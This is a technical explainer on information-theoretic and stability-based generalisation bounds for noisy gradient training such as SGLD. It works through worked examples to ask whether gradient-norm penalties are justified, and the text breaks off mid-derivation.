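# Gradient-norm penalties and generalisation in noisy gradient training: what information-theoretic bounds and experiments show

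## Noisy gradient training and the four gradient quantities that get confused

A gradient-norm penalty is a term added to a machine-learning model's loss so that training favours small gradients. Practitioners use such penalties in ordinary supervised learning, in generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one network produces synthetic data and another learns to tell it from real data, and in classifiers meant to withstand deliberately perturbed inputs. One theoretical argument for small gradients comes from information theory. If every training step adds random noise, and the gradient in each step is small or nearly the same whichever examples went into it, then the finished parameters carry little information about the particular training set. Such a model does, on average, about as well on new data as on the training data.

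Mathematicians have proved versions of this argument under stated assumptions. Whether a proof justifies a given penalty depends on which gradient quantity the theorem limits and which one the penalty shrinks. At least four different quantities are called "gradient norm" or something similar.

### The generalisation gap

A training set $S$ consists of $n$ examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, drawn independently from an unknown distribution $\mu$. A loss $\ell(w,z)$ scores how badly a model with parameters $w$ does on example $z$. The population loss is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the training loss is the average over the examples at hand:

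$$F_\mu(w)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu}[\ell(w,Z)],\qquad F_S(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w,Z_i).$$

The generalisation gap is $F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)$, where $W$ denotes the trained parameters. Many papers call this the generalisation error. Most of the theorems concern its expected value over the draw of the training set and the training algorithm's randomness.

A "fresh example" here means a new one drawn from the same distribution as the training data. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts disease from medical records. New patients from the same demographic, at the same hospital and under the same protocol, count as fresh examples. People in a high-altitude city have different blood oxygen levels, so a bound on the generalisation gap does not apply to them.

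A small gap also does not guarantee a good model. A classifier that ignores its training data has an expected gap of zero but may be useless. The expected population loss equals the expected training loss plus the expected gap, so a penalty makes the model worse if it raises the training loss by more than it reduces the gap.

### What SGD and SGLD do at each step

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks a random batch $B$ of $b$ training examples, averages their gradients, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

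$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,g_B(w_t),\qquad g_B(w)=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i\in B}\nabla_w\ell(w,Z_i).$$

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) makes the same move and then adds Gaussian noise to each of the $d$ parameters:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\,g_B(w_t)+\sigma\,\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_d).$$

The step size $\eta$ (the learning rate) scales the gradient's contribution to each parameter update. The batch size $b$ is the number of examples used to compute that gradient; at $b=n$ the batch is the whole training set, so the gradient has no sampling noise. The injected variance $\sigma^2$ sets how much random noise is added to each update.

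Papers differ in how they relate the noise to the step size. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, keep $\eta$ and $\sigma$ separate. Ge, Huang and Wu (2026), in *Statistical and Privacy Guarantees for Deep M-Regression via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, follow the older convention $\sigma^2=2\eta/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature and a larger $\beta$ means less noise. The choice determines how the step size affects the ratio of the squared length of the data-driven move to the noise variance, $\eta^2\|g_B\|^2/\sigma^2$. With $\sigma$ fixed, doubling the step size quadruples this ratio. Under the inverse-temperature convention, the ratio is $\eta\beta\|g_B\|^2/2$, so doubling the step size only doubles it.

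SGLD therefore has two sources of randomness, the batch draw and the injected noise. *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2026) separates them in its variance bound for a single run, where batch sampling contributes a term of order step size over batch size. In its simulations on a dataset of 16,384 points, the variance fell as the batch grew from 2 to 256, and it reached a floor once the step size was small enough for the sampling term to vanish.

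In the proofs, injected noise can limit the information the weights carry about the training data because its distribution does not depend on that data. Batch noise comes from the training data's own gradients. Pensia and colleagues therefore state that their method, which needs an independent noise term in each update, does not cover plain SGD.

Practitioners also usually change the step size and the batch size together. In the standard account, set out in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on language-model training, the best SGD step size grows roughly in proportion to $b$ while batches are small, then levels off past a certain batch size. An experiment that changes only one of the two may therefore compare a well-tuned run with a badly tuned one.

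### How much the parameters reveal about the data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $P$ departs from another, $Q$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate it with a fair die and a loaded one that only lands on even numbers. After the rolls 2, 4, 4, 2, 6, an observer may suspect the die is loaded but cannot be sure, whereas a single 3 proves it is fair. The divergence is asymmetric in the same way, since it is $\log 2$, or one bit, from loaded to fair but infinite from fair to loaded.

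Mutual information is a KL divergence of a particular kind. It compares the actual joint distribution of the trained parameters and the training set with the one they would have if they had nothing to do with each other:

$$I(W;S)=D\big(P_{W,S}\,\|\,P_W\otimes P_S\big).$$

It is zero exactly when $W$ and $S$ are independent.

In a toy task with 100 training examples, each example pairs an identity number with the result of a fair coin flip as its label. The numbers come from a range so large that repeats practically never happen. One algorithm stores the whole list and guesses "heads" for any number not on it. It makes no mistakes on the training set and is wrong half the time on new numbers, so the gap is 0.5, and its output reveals at least 100 bits, one for every label. Another algorithm compares two fixed rules, "always heads" and "always tails", and keeps whichever makes fewer training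 mistakes. Its output can take only two values, so it reveals at most one bit. In general, a choice among $k$ options reveals at most $\log k$, as Xu and Raginsky (2017) point out in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. The second algorithm's training error averages about 46 per cent and its gap about 0.04. Both algorithms are wrong half the time on new data, but their gaps differ. The theorem that Xu and Raginsky proved uses $I(W;S)$ to bound the expected gap, not the error on new data.

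Neural networks raise a difficulty that the toy task hides. When a deterministic algorithm turns continuous data into continuous-valued parameters, the mutual information is generally infinite, because the exact parameters pin down something exact about the data. Injected noise removes the problem. Suppose that from the same current parameters two possible batches would give gradients $g$ and $g'$. SGLD then places the next parameters in one of two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, with centres $\eta\|g-g'\|$ apart, and the KL divergence between the clouds is

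$$\frac{\eta^2\|g-g'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

For a single parameter with gradients 3 and −1, step size 0.1 and $\sigma=0.4$, that comes to 0.5 nats (a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Doubling $\sigma$ cuts it to 0.125 nats. The formula depends on the difference between the gradients. Capping their length also caps this difference, but long gradients leak no information if they are identical.

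The theorems also need the loss to behave. A random quantity $X$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $R$ if

$$\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)}\right]\le\frac{\lambda^2R^2}{2}\quad\text{for every real }\lambda,$$

which means, roughly, that extreme values are no more common than under a Gaussian with standard deviation $R$. Any loss confined to an interval $[a,b]$ qualifies with $R=(b-a)/2$, so the plain error count, 0 for right and 1 for wrong, has $R=0.5$. An unbounded loss may qualify or may not, and its constant may be hard to find out. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) names an unknown $R$ as one possible reason why a gradient-based estimate came out well above the gap actually observed.

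### Four gradient quantities

Write $g_i=\nabla_w\ell(w,Z_i)$ for the gradient of one example and $\bar g=\frac1n\sum_i g_i$ for the mean over the training set. The full-batch gradient norm is $\|\bar g\|$, the steepness of the training loss at the current parameters. The batch gradient norm is $\|g_B\|$, the length of the gradient that SGD actually uses, and it changes with every draw. The gradient variance,

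$$V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|g_i-\bar g\|^2,$$

measures how much the examples disagree about where to go. The norm of the gradient with respect to the input, $\|\nabla_x\ell\|$ or the corresponding quantity for the model's output, describes how sharply the loss or output changes when the input moves and the parameters stay put.

An exact identity links the first three when SGD draws its batch with replacement. The batch gradient is $\bar g$ plus an error that averages to zero. On squaring and averaging, the cross term drops out, and because the $b$ draws are independent the mean squared error is $V/b$:

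$$\mathbb{E}\|g_B\|^2=\|\bar g\|^2+\frac{V}{b}.$$

Two examples with scalar gradients 3 and −1 have a mean gradient of 1, whose square is also 1. Each gradient lies 2 from the mean, so $V=4$. At $b=1$ the squared batch gradient is 9 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is $5 = 1+4$. At $b=2$ the four equally likely batches have mean gradients 3, 1, 1 and −1, and the average of their squares is $3 = 1+4/2$.

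These numbers come from a simple problem. The training set consists of −2 and 2, and the loss is $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$, so each gradient is $w-z$. At $w=1$ the gradients are 3 and −1. Full-batch gradient descent moves $w$ to 0, where they are 2 and −2. The full-batch norm is now zero, so full-batch training has finished, but the variance is still 4 and the mean squared batch gradient at $b=1$ is also 4. A single-example SGD step from $w=0$ still moves $w$ by $2\eta$. A penalty on the full-batch norm cannot reduce the variance, which is the same at every value of $w$ in this problem. The KL divergence between the two possible SGLD steps is 0.5 nats at both $w=1$ and $w=0$, so the steps are just as informative about which example the algorithm drew when the average loss is flat.

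The variance term can be measured in real networks by recording the mean squared gradient norm at two batch sizes, applying the identity to each, and solving the two equations for $\|\bar g\|^2$ and $V$. Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *OpenGNS* for 433 training runs, with models of 11 million to a billion parameters. The ratio $V/\|\bar g\|^2$ reached about a million for GPT-style language models (counted in tokens of text), tens of thousands for image classifiers, and hundreds for diffusion models, which generate images. At a ratio of 10,000 and a batch of 128 images, the variance term is 78 times the squared full-batch norm, so the batch gradient norm almost entirely measures disagreement among the per-example gradients. For a diffusion model with a batch of a few hundred, the two terms are of similar size. In the language-model runs, the ratio varied nearly tenfold with the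 learning rate alone. The batch size therefore needs checking before a logged batch gradient norm is read as the steepness of the training loss.

In practice, SGD usually samples data without replacement. Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, show that the variance term in the identity then becomes $\frac{n-b}{n-1}\cdot\frac{V}{b}$. The factor $\frac{n-b}{n-1}$ hardly matters for 50,000 examples and batches of 128, where it is 0.997, but it is zero when $b=n$.

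The word "variance" causes more confusion, because papers measure it around different means. Zantedeschi and Muthuraman (2026), in *Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, distinguish the spread of batch gradients around the mean of one fixed training set from their spread around the population gradient when every batch consists of fresh data. For a batch containing the whole training set, the first variance is zero, but the second is still $1/n$ of the per-example variance, since another training set would have given another gradient. Some proofs instead use the difference between the batch gradient and a prediction of it from the other training examples, a difference called gradient incoherence.

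The identity does not include the input gradient. For a one-parameter model that predicts $wx$, with loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$, the gradient with respect to the parameter is $(wx-y)x$ and the gradient with respect to the input is $(wx-y)w$. These are −1 and 0 at $w=0$, $x=1$, $y=1$, and 0 and −1 at $w=1$, $x=0$, $y=1$. Since either gradient can be zero when the other is not, a theorem that limits parameter gradients needs a further argument to support a penalty on input gradients.

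### Kinds of evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether small gradients help generalisation. An upper-bound proof shows that the generalisation gap must be small when some gradient quantity is small, but doesn't determine whether the gap is small when that quantity is large. A counterexample, such as a learning problem whose gap is small while the bound stays large, shows a limit on what a method of proof can explain, though the problem may not resemble a trained network. Measurements on real networks can show whether a quantity rises and falls with the gap. For example, *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* compares the gap with $b$ times the average squared batch gradient norm, which by the identity is roughly $V+b\|\bar g\|^2$. Such measurements cannot show that lowering the quantity would lower the gap. Testing that requires a controlled experiment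 that adds a penalty or changes the step size and keeps the rest of training fixed, and even then the intervention often changes several of the four gradient quantities together.

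## Proofs that start from a limit on gradient size

The earliest information-theoretic proofs for noisy gradient training assume that no update direction is longer than a fixed limit $L$. They use a general inequality to bound the generalisation gap in terms of how much information the trained model contains about its training set, then argue that short steps under heavy noise can add only a little of this information.

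### From information to the gap

Xu and Raginsky supplied the inequality. If the loss of every fixed $w$ is sub-Gaussian with constant $R$, then

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{n}\,I(W;S)}.$$

Daniel Russo and James Zou had earlier proved a version for algorithms that choose from a finite list of models.

To see why the inequality holds, imagine a second pair, $\bar W$ and $\bar S$, in which the model comes from some other training set. The examples in $\bar S$ are fresh for $\bar W$, so the expected gap of this pair is zero. The real pair can only depart from zero as far as its distribution departs from that of the imaginary pair, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is the mutual information. An inequality due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan makes this exact. For any distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $f$ for which the right side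 is finite,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)\ge\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\log\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f].$$

Let $P$ be the distribution of the real pair, $Q$ that of the imaginary one, and $f=\lambda(F_\mu-F_S)$ for some number $\lambda$. Under $P$, the mean of $f$ is $\lambda\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the expected gap. Under $Q$, the difference $F_\mu-F_S$ is, for each fixed model, an average of $n$ independent errors with mean zero, so it is sub-Gaussian with constant $R/\sqrt n$. Hence

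$$I(W;S)\ge\lambda\Delta-\frac{\lambda^2R^2}{2n}.$$

The right side is largest at $\lambda=n\Delta/R^2$, where it equals $n\Delta^2/(2R^2)$, and rearranging gives the bound. (Xu and Raginsky put the training loss alone into $f$. Subtracting the population loss is safer, because that loss varies from model to model and the sub-Gaussian assumption does not limit the variation.)

In the coin-flip task, the output of the algorithm that picks one of two rules contains at most 0.69 nats of information about the training data, so the bound is 0.059. The actual gap is about 0.04. For the algorithm that stores the whole list, the bound would be 0.59 from the labels alone, and including the identity numbers raises it above 1, although the actual gap is 0.5.

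Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues construct a learning problem in which the bound exceeds the true gap by a factor of at most 1.7 for every $n$, so nobody can improve the inequality by more than a constant factor for every algorithm at once. For a loss between 0 and 1, they also prove a version that takes the smaller of the original bound and $\sqrt{1-e^{-I(W;S)/n}}$, so it never exceeds 1.

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, measure the information about each training example separately. They bound the gap by the average of $\sqrt{2R^2I(W;Z_i)}$ over the examples, which is never larger than the original bound, and also use this to tighten the results for SGLD. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) starts its analysis of data augmentation from both versions of the bound.

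### How much information noisy steps can collect

Pensia and colleagues study updates of the form

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta_t\,u(W_{t-1},B_t)+\sigma_t\xi_t,$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$ and $u$ is any direction computed from the current parameters and that batch. They assume that $\|u\|\le L$ for all parameters and all batches, and that the choice of batches ignores the parameters. The loss may be non-convex, and $u$ need not be a gradient at all, which becomes important once someone clips gradients or adds a penalty.

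The derivation begins by passing from the final parameters to the whole path. Whatever the algorithm returns, whether the last iterate or an average of several, it computes from $W_1,\dots,W_T$, and the training set influences this path only through the batches. Processing cannot add information, so

$$I(W;S)\le I(W_1,\dots,W_T;\,B_1,\dots,B_T).$$

This step overestimates the information in the final parameters because it counts everything revealed along the path, including information from early training steps that later noise has erased.

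The chain rule for mutual information then splits the right side into one term per step. Given the previous parameters and the current batch, the other batches say nothing more about $W_t$, so each term is at most

$$h(W_t\mid W_{t-1})-h(W_t\mid W_{t-1},B_t),$$

where $h$ is the differential entropy, a logarithmic measure of how widely a continuous quantity spreads. If the batch is known, only the injected noise is uncertain, and its entropy is $\frac d2\log(2\pi e\sigma_t^2)$. If the batch is unknown, the move from $W_{t-1}$ to $W_t$ has a mean squared length of at most $\eta_t^2L^2+d\sigma_t^2$. Of all distributions with a given mean squared length, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy, here $\frac d2\log\big(2\pi e(\sigma_t^2+\eta_t^2L^2/d)\big)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the limit for a single step:

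$$\frac d2\log\left(1+\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{d\sigma_t^2}\right)\le\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

Communications engineers use the left-hand formula for the capacity of a Gaussian channel, a noisy line that carries a signal of limited power. In training, the gradient step is the signal. Summing over the steps and inserting the total into the inequality of Xu and Raginsky yields

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\frac{\eta_t^2L^2}{\sigma_t^2}},$$

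or $RL\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{T/n}$ when the step size and noise stay constant.

The theorem's bound depends on a cap on the batch gradient norm, which must hold even at parameter values that training never visits. The entropy argument also counts any component that all batch gradients share, which increases the bound even though such a component leaks no information. Bounds based on gradient variance exclude this component.

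Pensia and colleagues extend the same argument to momentum by treating the velocity and the parameters as one vector of length $2d$ and adding noise to both halves. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is $\sqrt2$ times as large as without momentum.

### A worked example

Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, so that $R=0.5$, with $n=50{,}000$ examples, $T=10{,}000$ steps and $\eta=\sigma=0.01$. If $L=1$, each step reveals at most 0.5 nats of information about the data, so the whole run reveals at most 5,000 nats. The bound on the gap is then $0.5\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.22. If $L=10$, the limit on the information is a hundred times larger and the bound rises to 2.2, which is vacuous because the gap cannot exceed 1. The version for bounded losses gives 0.99998, which is almost the largest gap possible. Getting back to 0.22 with $L=10$ would require stopping after 100 steps, collecting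 five million examples, or raising $\sigma$ to 0.1.

Even the bound of 0.22 requires a lot of noise. In a network with a million parameters, the noise vector at each step has length $\sigma\sqrt d$, about 10, while the gradient part of the step is at most 0.01 long when $L=1$ and at most 0.1 when $L=10$. Noise accumulates more slowly than a steady drift. Over 10,000 steps it displaces the parameters by about 1,000, and gradient steps with $L=10$ could move them as far if they all pointed the same way, but they do not. Many directions in a large network barely affect the loss, so the damage need not be proportional to the noise vector's length, but ordinary training seems unlikely to work when the noise is 100 times as long as the gradient part at every step.

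The number of parameters does not appear in the gap bound because $\sigma$ is the noise per coordinate, so a larger network receives more noise in total. Pensia and colleagues also analyse noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\eta$. The length of this noise vector stays close to $\eta$ however many parameters there are. For this noise, their information bound is $Td\log(1+L)$, which is about 690,000 nats per step for $L=1$ and a million parameters. With Gaussian noise of the same total length, the bound is still about 350,000 nats per step.

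A common schedule for SGLD sets $\eta_t=c/t$ and $\sigma_t=\sqrt{\eta_t}$, and the gap bound becomes

$$\frac{RL}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{c\log T+c}.$$

With $c=1$ and $L=10$ in the example above, this is only 0.07. But over the run, the noise moves a million parameters by about 3,100, while the gradient steps move them by at most 98.

### The price of noise

The gap is only one part of the loss on new data, and Pensia and colleagues work out the other part for convex losses. If the algorithm returns the average of its iterates, the expected training loss exceeds its minimum by at most

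$$\frac{G^2}{2\eta T}+\frac{\eta L^2}{2}+\frac{d\sigma^2}{2\eta},$$

where $G$ is the distance from the starting point to the minimiser of the training loss, taken at its largest over all training sets. The three terms stand for the distance still to travel, the overshooting that comes with finite steps, and the injected noise. Adding the gap bound limits the excess risk, which is the expected loss on new data minus the lowest value that any $w$ attains.

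More noise reduces the gap bound and raises the noise term. Minimising the gap bound alone would mean taking no steps, taking steps of size zero, or adding unlimited noise, and the model would learn nothing.

With the settings of the worked example and a million parameters, the noise term is 5,000, while the gap bound is 0.22. The noise term falls to 0.1 only for a model with 20 parameters. With $G=L=1$, the other two optimisation terms are 0.005 each, so the guarantee for that model adds up to 0.33.

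Choosing $\eta$ and $\sigma$ to balance the terms gives an excess risk of at most

$$2GL\sqrt{\frac{1}{2T}+\frac{R}{GL}\sqrt{\frac dn}}.$$

(The paper's step-size formula has $\sqrt{dT}$ where the algebra requires $T\sqrt d$.) However long training continues, this guarantee cannot fall below $2\sqrt{RGL}\,(d/n)^{1/4}$. With $R=0.5$ and $G=L=1$, reaching 0.1 takes 40,000 examples per parameter, far more than large networks have. The guarantee depends on the number of parameters, although the gap bound does not, because the gap bound needs noise and the harm from that noise grows with $d$.

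### What clipping and penalties do to the bound

Every term that contains $L$ favours a small $L$, and there are two obvious ways to pursue one.

Gradient clipping rescales any gradient longer than a threshold $C$ to length $C$ and leaves the others unchanged. The theorem's assumption then holds with $L=C$ at every parameter value. The same proof applies because the theorem covers any update direction of limited length. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2023), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage*, also describe clipping as a common way to enforce the limit.

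The optimisation bound is more fragile because it requires the average update to equal the gradient of the training loss. In the earlier example, with training set −2 and 2 and loss $\frac12(w-z)^2$, the gradients are $w+2$ and $w-2$. Clipping each to length 1 makes them 1 and −1 for every $w$ between −1 and 1. The average update there is zero, so training no longer moves the parameter towards the minimum at 0 on average, even though the loss is 2 at the minimum and 2.5 at $w=\pm1$. Clipping does reduce the divergence between the two possible steps, from 0.5 to 0.125 nats with $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.4$. Experiments are needed to show how much clipping helps or harms trained networks.

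A penalty only encourages small gradients, and it changes the update as well. Suppose the training objective becomes $F_S+\frac\lambda2\|\nabla F_S\|^2$. The gradient of this objective is

$$\nabla F_S+\lambda H\,\nabla F_S,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The theorem has to limit the length of the whole sum, because the whole sum is what moves the parameters. Along a direction with curvature 50, a penalty with $\lambda=0.1$ makes the update six times as long as the plain gradient at the same point. For a convex loss the penalised update is never shorter than the plain one, so the penalty cannot lower $L$ and will usually raise it. Penalising the norm instead of its square adds the term $\lambda H\nabla F_S/\|\nabla F_S\|$, which need not shrink when the gradient does.

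The penalty may still help by steering training towards regions where all the gradients are small. The theorem of Pensia and colleagues doesn't account for this, because $L$ is a maximum over every parameter value, including those that the penalty keeps training away from. Accounting for it requires a bound that uses the gradients along the actual path.

### Faster rates and actual gradient norms

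In *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017) proved one such bound and a second that keeps the cap $L$ but shrinks faster as the training set grows. Li, Luo and Qiao (2019), in *On Generalization Error Bounds of Noisy Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Learning*, obtained both advantages in a single theorem. The table gives the results in common notation, assuming constant $\eta$ and $\sigma$. The last row also assumes a loss between 0 and 1.

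| Result | Bound on the gap | Gradient quantity | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensia and colleagues | $RL\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{T/n}$ | Cap on every update | Any step size |
| Mou and colleagues, stability | Order $\frac{L}{n}\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt T$ | Cap on every gradient | $\eta$ below about $0.7\sigma/L$ |
| Mou and colleagues, PAC-Bayes | Order $\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_t a_t q_t}$ | $q_t$: mean squared batch gradient norm at step $t$ | A penalty on the squared size of the weights, which makes the factor $a_t$ smaller for older steps |
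| Li and colleagues | $\frac{5.7}{n}\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_t p_t}$ | $p_t$: mean squared norm of single-example gradients at step $t$ | $\eta$ at most about $\sigma/(14L)$, $b\le n/2$ |

If $L$ and $\eta/\sigma$ stay fixed, the $1/\sqrt n$ bound of Pensia and colleagues is small only while the number of steps is well below the number of examples, $n$. The $1/n$ bounds stay small until the number of steps approaches $n^2$, which is 2.5 billion for 50,000 examples.

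These proofs get the faster rate by comparing only training runs on two datasets that differ in a single example, which has little influence on an average over many. When the loss is non-convex and training has no noise, even that small influence can change where the parameters end up. Mou and colleagues describe a "fence-sitting" problem, in which the parameters arrive near a ridge between two valleys and one changed example tips them to the other side. Gaussian noise makes the choice of valley random for both datasets, so the two runs have similar distributions over outcomes.

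The conditions are correspondingly strict. The worked example has $\eta=\sigma$ and fails them even when $L=1$. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.2 satisfies them and gives bounds of about 0.011 from Pensia and colleagues and 0.0006 from Li and colleagues, but the noise vector for a million parameters then has length 200. Li and colleagues show that the largest single-example gradient at the current step can replace $L$ in the condition, and that clipping can enforce the condition. They also give a version with a condition ten times looser and a constant about ten times as large.

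Their sum also shows more precisely how a penalty would affect the bound. By the identity for batches of one, the mean squared norm of single-example gradients is $\|\bar g\|^2+V$, and $V$ was much larger than the other term in the image classifiers that Aach and colleagues measured. A penalty that reduced the full-batch norm to zero in such a network would therefore leave the bound almost unchanged unless it also reduced the variance. The theorem also assumes that the training objective is an average of separate terms, one for each example. A penalty on the full-batch norm breaks this assumption because squaring the average gradient multiplies different examples' gradients together, whereas a penalty on each example's own gradient norm keeps the terms separate.

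Li and colleagues also consider the limit of very small steps, in which training becomes a continuous random motion. With a penalty on the squared size of the weights, they prove a bound of order $1/n$ that levels off as training continues. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound contains the factor $e^{4\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the inverse temperature. At $\beta=10$, this factor is about $2\times10^{17}$, so the bound is informative only when training is very noisy.

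All the bounds on an expected gap leave open how often a single run does much worse. Issa and colleagues address this with maximal leakage, which measures how much seeing the trained parameters can multiply someone's chance of guessing a secret about the training set. They build on the inequality

$$\Pr\big(|F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\left(\mathcal L-\frac{nt^2}{2R^2}\right),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the leakage in nats. To be 99 per cent sure that the gap is below 0.1 when $R=0.5$, this inequality requires about 50 examples for each nat of leakage. The corresponding theorem of Xu and Raginsky requires 20,000 examples for each nat of mutual information.

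Leakage can, however, be far larger than mutual information. Issa and colleagues' bound on leakage for Gaussian noise contains a term that grows like $\sqrt d\,\eta L/\sigma$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, although they remark that the bound goes to zero as $d$ grows. With a million parameters, $L=1$ and $\eta=\sigma$, this term is about 1,000 nats per step, compared with half a nat of mutual information. Over 10,000 steps, a guarantee based on leakage would need some 500 million examples, and one based on mutual information 100 million. Laplace noise avoids the growth with $d$ if the algorithm limits the sum of the absolute values of the update's coordinates, but for a gradient spread evenly over a million parameters, that sum is 1,000 times the Euclidean length.

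### Small gradients without injected noise

Small gradients can help even if nobody adds noise. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, follow two runs of SGD on datasets that differ in one example, with the same random choices in both. At each step there is a probability of only $1/n$ that SGD draws the differing example, and the two runs then move apart by at most $2\eta L$. If the loss is convex and smooth and the step size is not too large, the other steps never increase the distance. The expected distance at the end is thus at most $\frac{2L}{n}\sum_t\eta_t$. Since the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the gap satisfies

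$$\big|\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)]\big|\le\frac{2L^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^T\eta_t.$$

For the worked example, this gives 0.004 when $L=1$ and 0.4 when $L=10$, without any noise. The bound grows with $L^2$ because $L$ limits both how far a single example can move the parameters and how much that move can change the loss. For a convex problem with small gradients, stability therefore gives a better guarantee than the mutual-information bound and avoids the drawbacks of adding noise.

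The argument is much weaker for neural networks, which are not convex. If the gradient can change by up to $M$ per unit of distance, an ordinary step of size $\eta$ can multiply the distance between the runs by $1+M\eta$, and a whole run can multiply it by roughly $\exp(M\sum_t\eta_t)$. With $M=1$ and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, that is $e^{100}$. Hardt and colleagues limit this growth by shrinking the step size in proportion to $1/t$, because the runs usually first encounter the differing example late, when the steps are already small. But practitioners rarely use such a schedule because it trains slowly. In *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026) found that an image classifier trained with steps proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ learned faster and ended up more accurate than one trained with steps proportional to $1/t$.

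Ma and colleagues prove that, in some networks, stability can allow step sizes that decay like $1/\sqrt t$ rather than $1/t$. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c>0$ multiplies its output by a fixed power of $c$. In a two-class problem only the sign of the output matters, so the predictions depend on the direction of the weight vector, not its length. When the fixed power is three, the effective step size for the direction is $\eta_t\|w_t\|$. As the weights shrink during training, a step size of order $1/\sqrt t$ can therefore act on the direction like one of order $1/t$, and the usual stability argument applies.

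The theorem shows that some schedules with that decay are suitable, but not that all are. It also assumes noisy labels and a training loss that never falls below half the best achievable population loss. Networks that memorise their noisy labels violate the assumption about training loss. SGLD bounds allow constant step sizes in non-convex problems without any such condition on the training loss, but only because the injected noise keeps the two runs from separating.

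## Proofs that replace gradient size with gradient variance

The bound of Pensia and colleagues includes the component that all batch gradients share, although that component leaks no information. Their proof measures how far each step moves the parameters. Later proofs instead measure how much each step differs from a prediction based on other training examples, which removes the shared component and leaves only the differences between examples' gradients.

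### Forecasting each step from the other examples

In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates*, Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues (2019) randomly split the training set into examples used for the forecast and examples held out. Their best choice holds out a single example, $Z_j$. Training does not depend on which example is held out, so the expected training loss equals the expected loss on $Z_j$, and the expected generalisation gap is the expected difference between the population loss and the loss on $Z_j$.

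Let $Q$ be the distribution of the trained parameters for a given training set and sequence of batches. Let $P$ be any distribution that may depend on the batch sequence and the other $n-1$ examples, but not on $Z_j$. If the parameters came from $P$, then $Z_j$ would be a fresh example and the expected difference would be zero. The inequality of Donsker and Varadhan limits how far the real value can depart from zero. For a loss between 0 and 1, it gives

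$$\mathbb{E}[F_\mu(W)-F_S(W)]\le\mathbb{E}\sqrt{\tfrac12 D(Q\,\|\,P)}.$$

Nothing in this formula divides by $n$. The bound shrinks as the training set grows because one example has less influence on the run.

Negrea and colleagues call $P$ a data-dependent prior. To construct it, they imagine a second run of SGLD with the same batches and the same amount of noise. Whenever a batch contains $Z_j$, the second run replaces that example's gradient with the average gradient of the other $n-1$ examples. The error in this forecast of the batch gradient is the gradient incoherence,

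$$\xi_t=\frac1b\Big(g_j-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\ne j}g_i\Big)\ \text{ if the batch contains } Z_j,\qquad \xi_t=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

From the same current parameters, the real step and the forecast step are two Gaussians with covariance $\frac{2\eta}{\beta}I_d$ and means $\eta\|\xi_t\|$ apart. The formula for two Gaussian clouds of equal spread then gives the contribution of one step:

$$\frac{\eta^2\|\xi_t\|^2}{2\cdot 2\eta/\beta}=\frac{\beta\eta\|\xi_t\|^2}{4}.$$

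(The paper gives half this value for a single step, which makes its final bounds too small by a factor of $\sqrt2$.) By the chain rule, the divergence between the two whole runs is the sum of these terms.

The average size of the terms follows from the definition of $V$. A batch of $b$ examples contains $Z_j$ with probability $b/n$, and the gradient $g_j$ lies $\frac{n}{n-1}$ times as far from the mean of the others as from $\bar g$. The mean of $\|\xi_t\|^2$ is therefore close to $V_t/(bn)$, where $V_t$ is the expected gradient variance at step $t$. With constant step size and noise $\sigma$, the bound becomes

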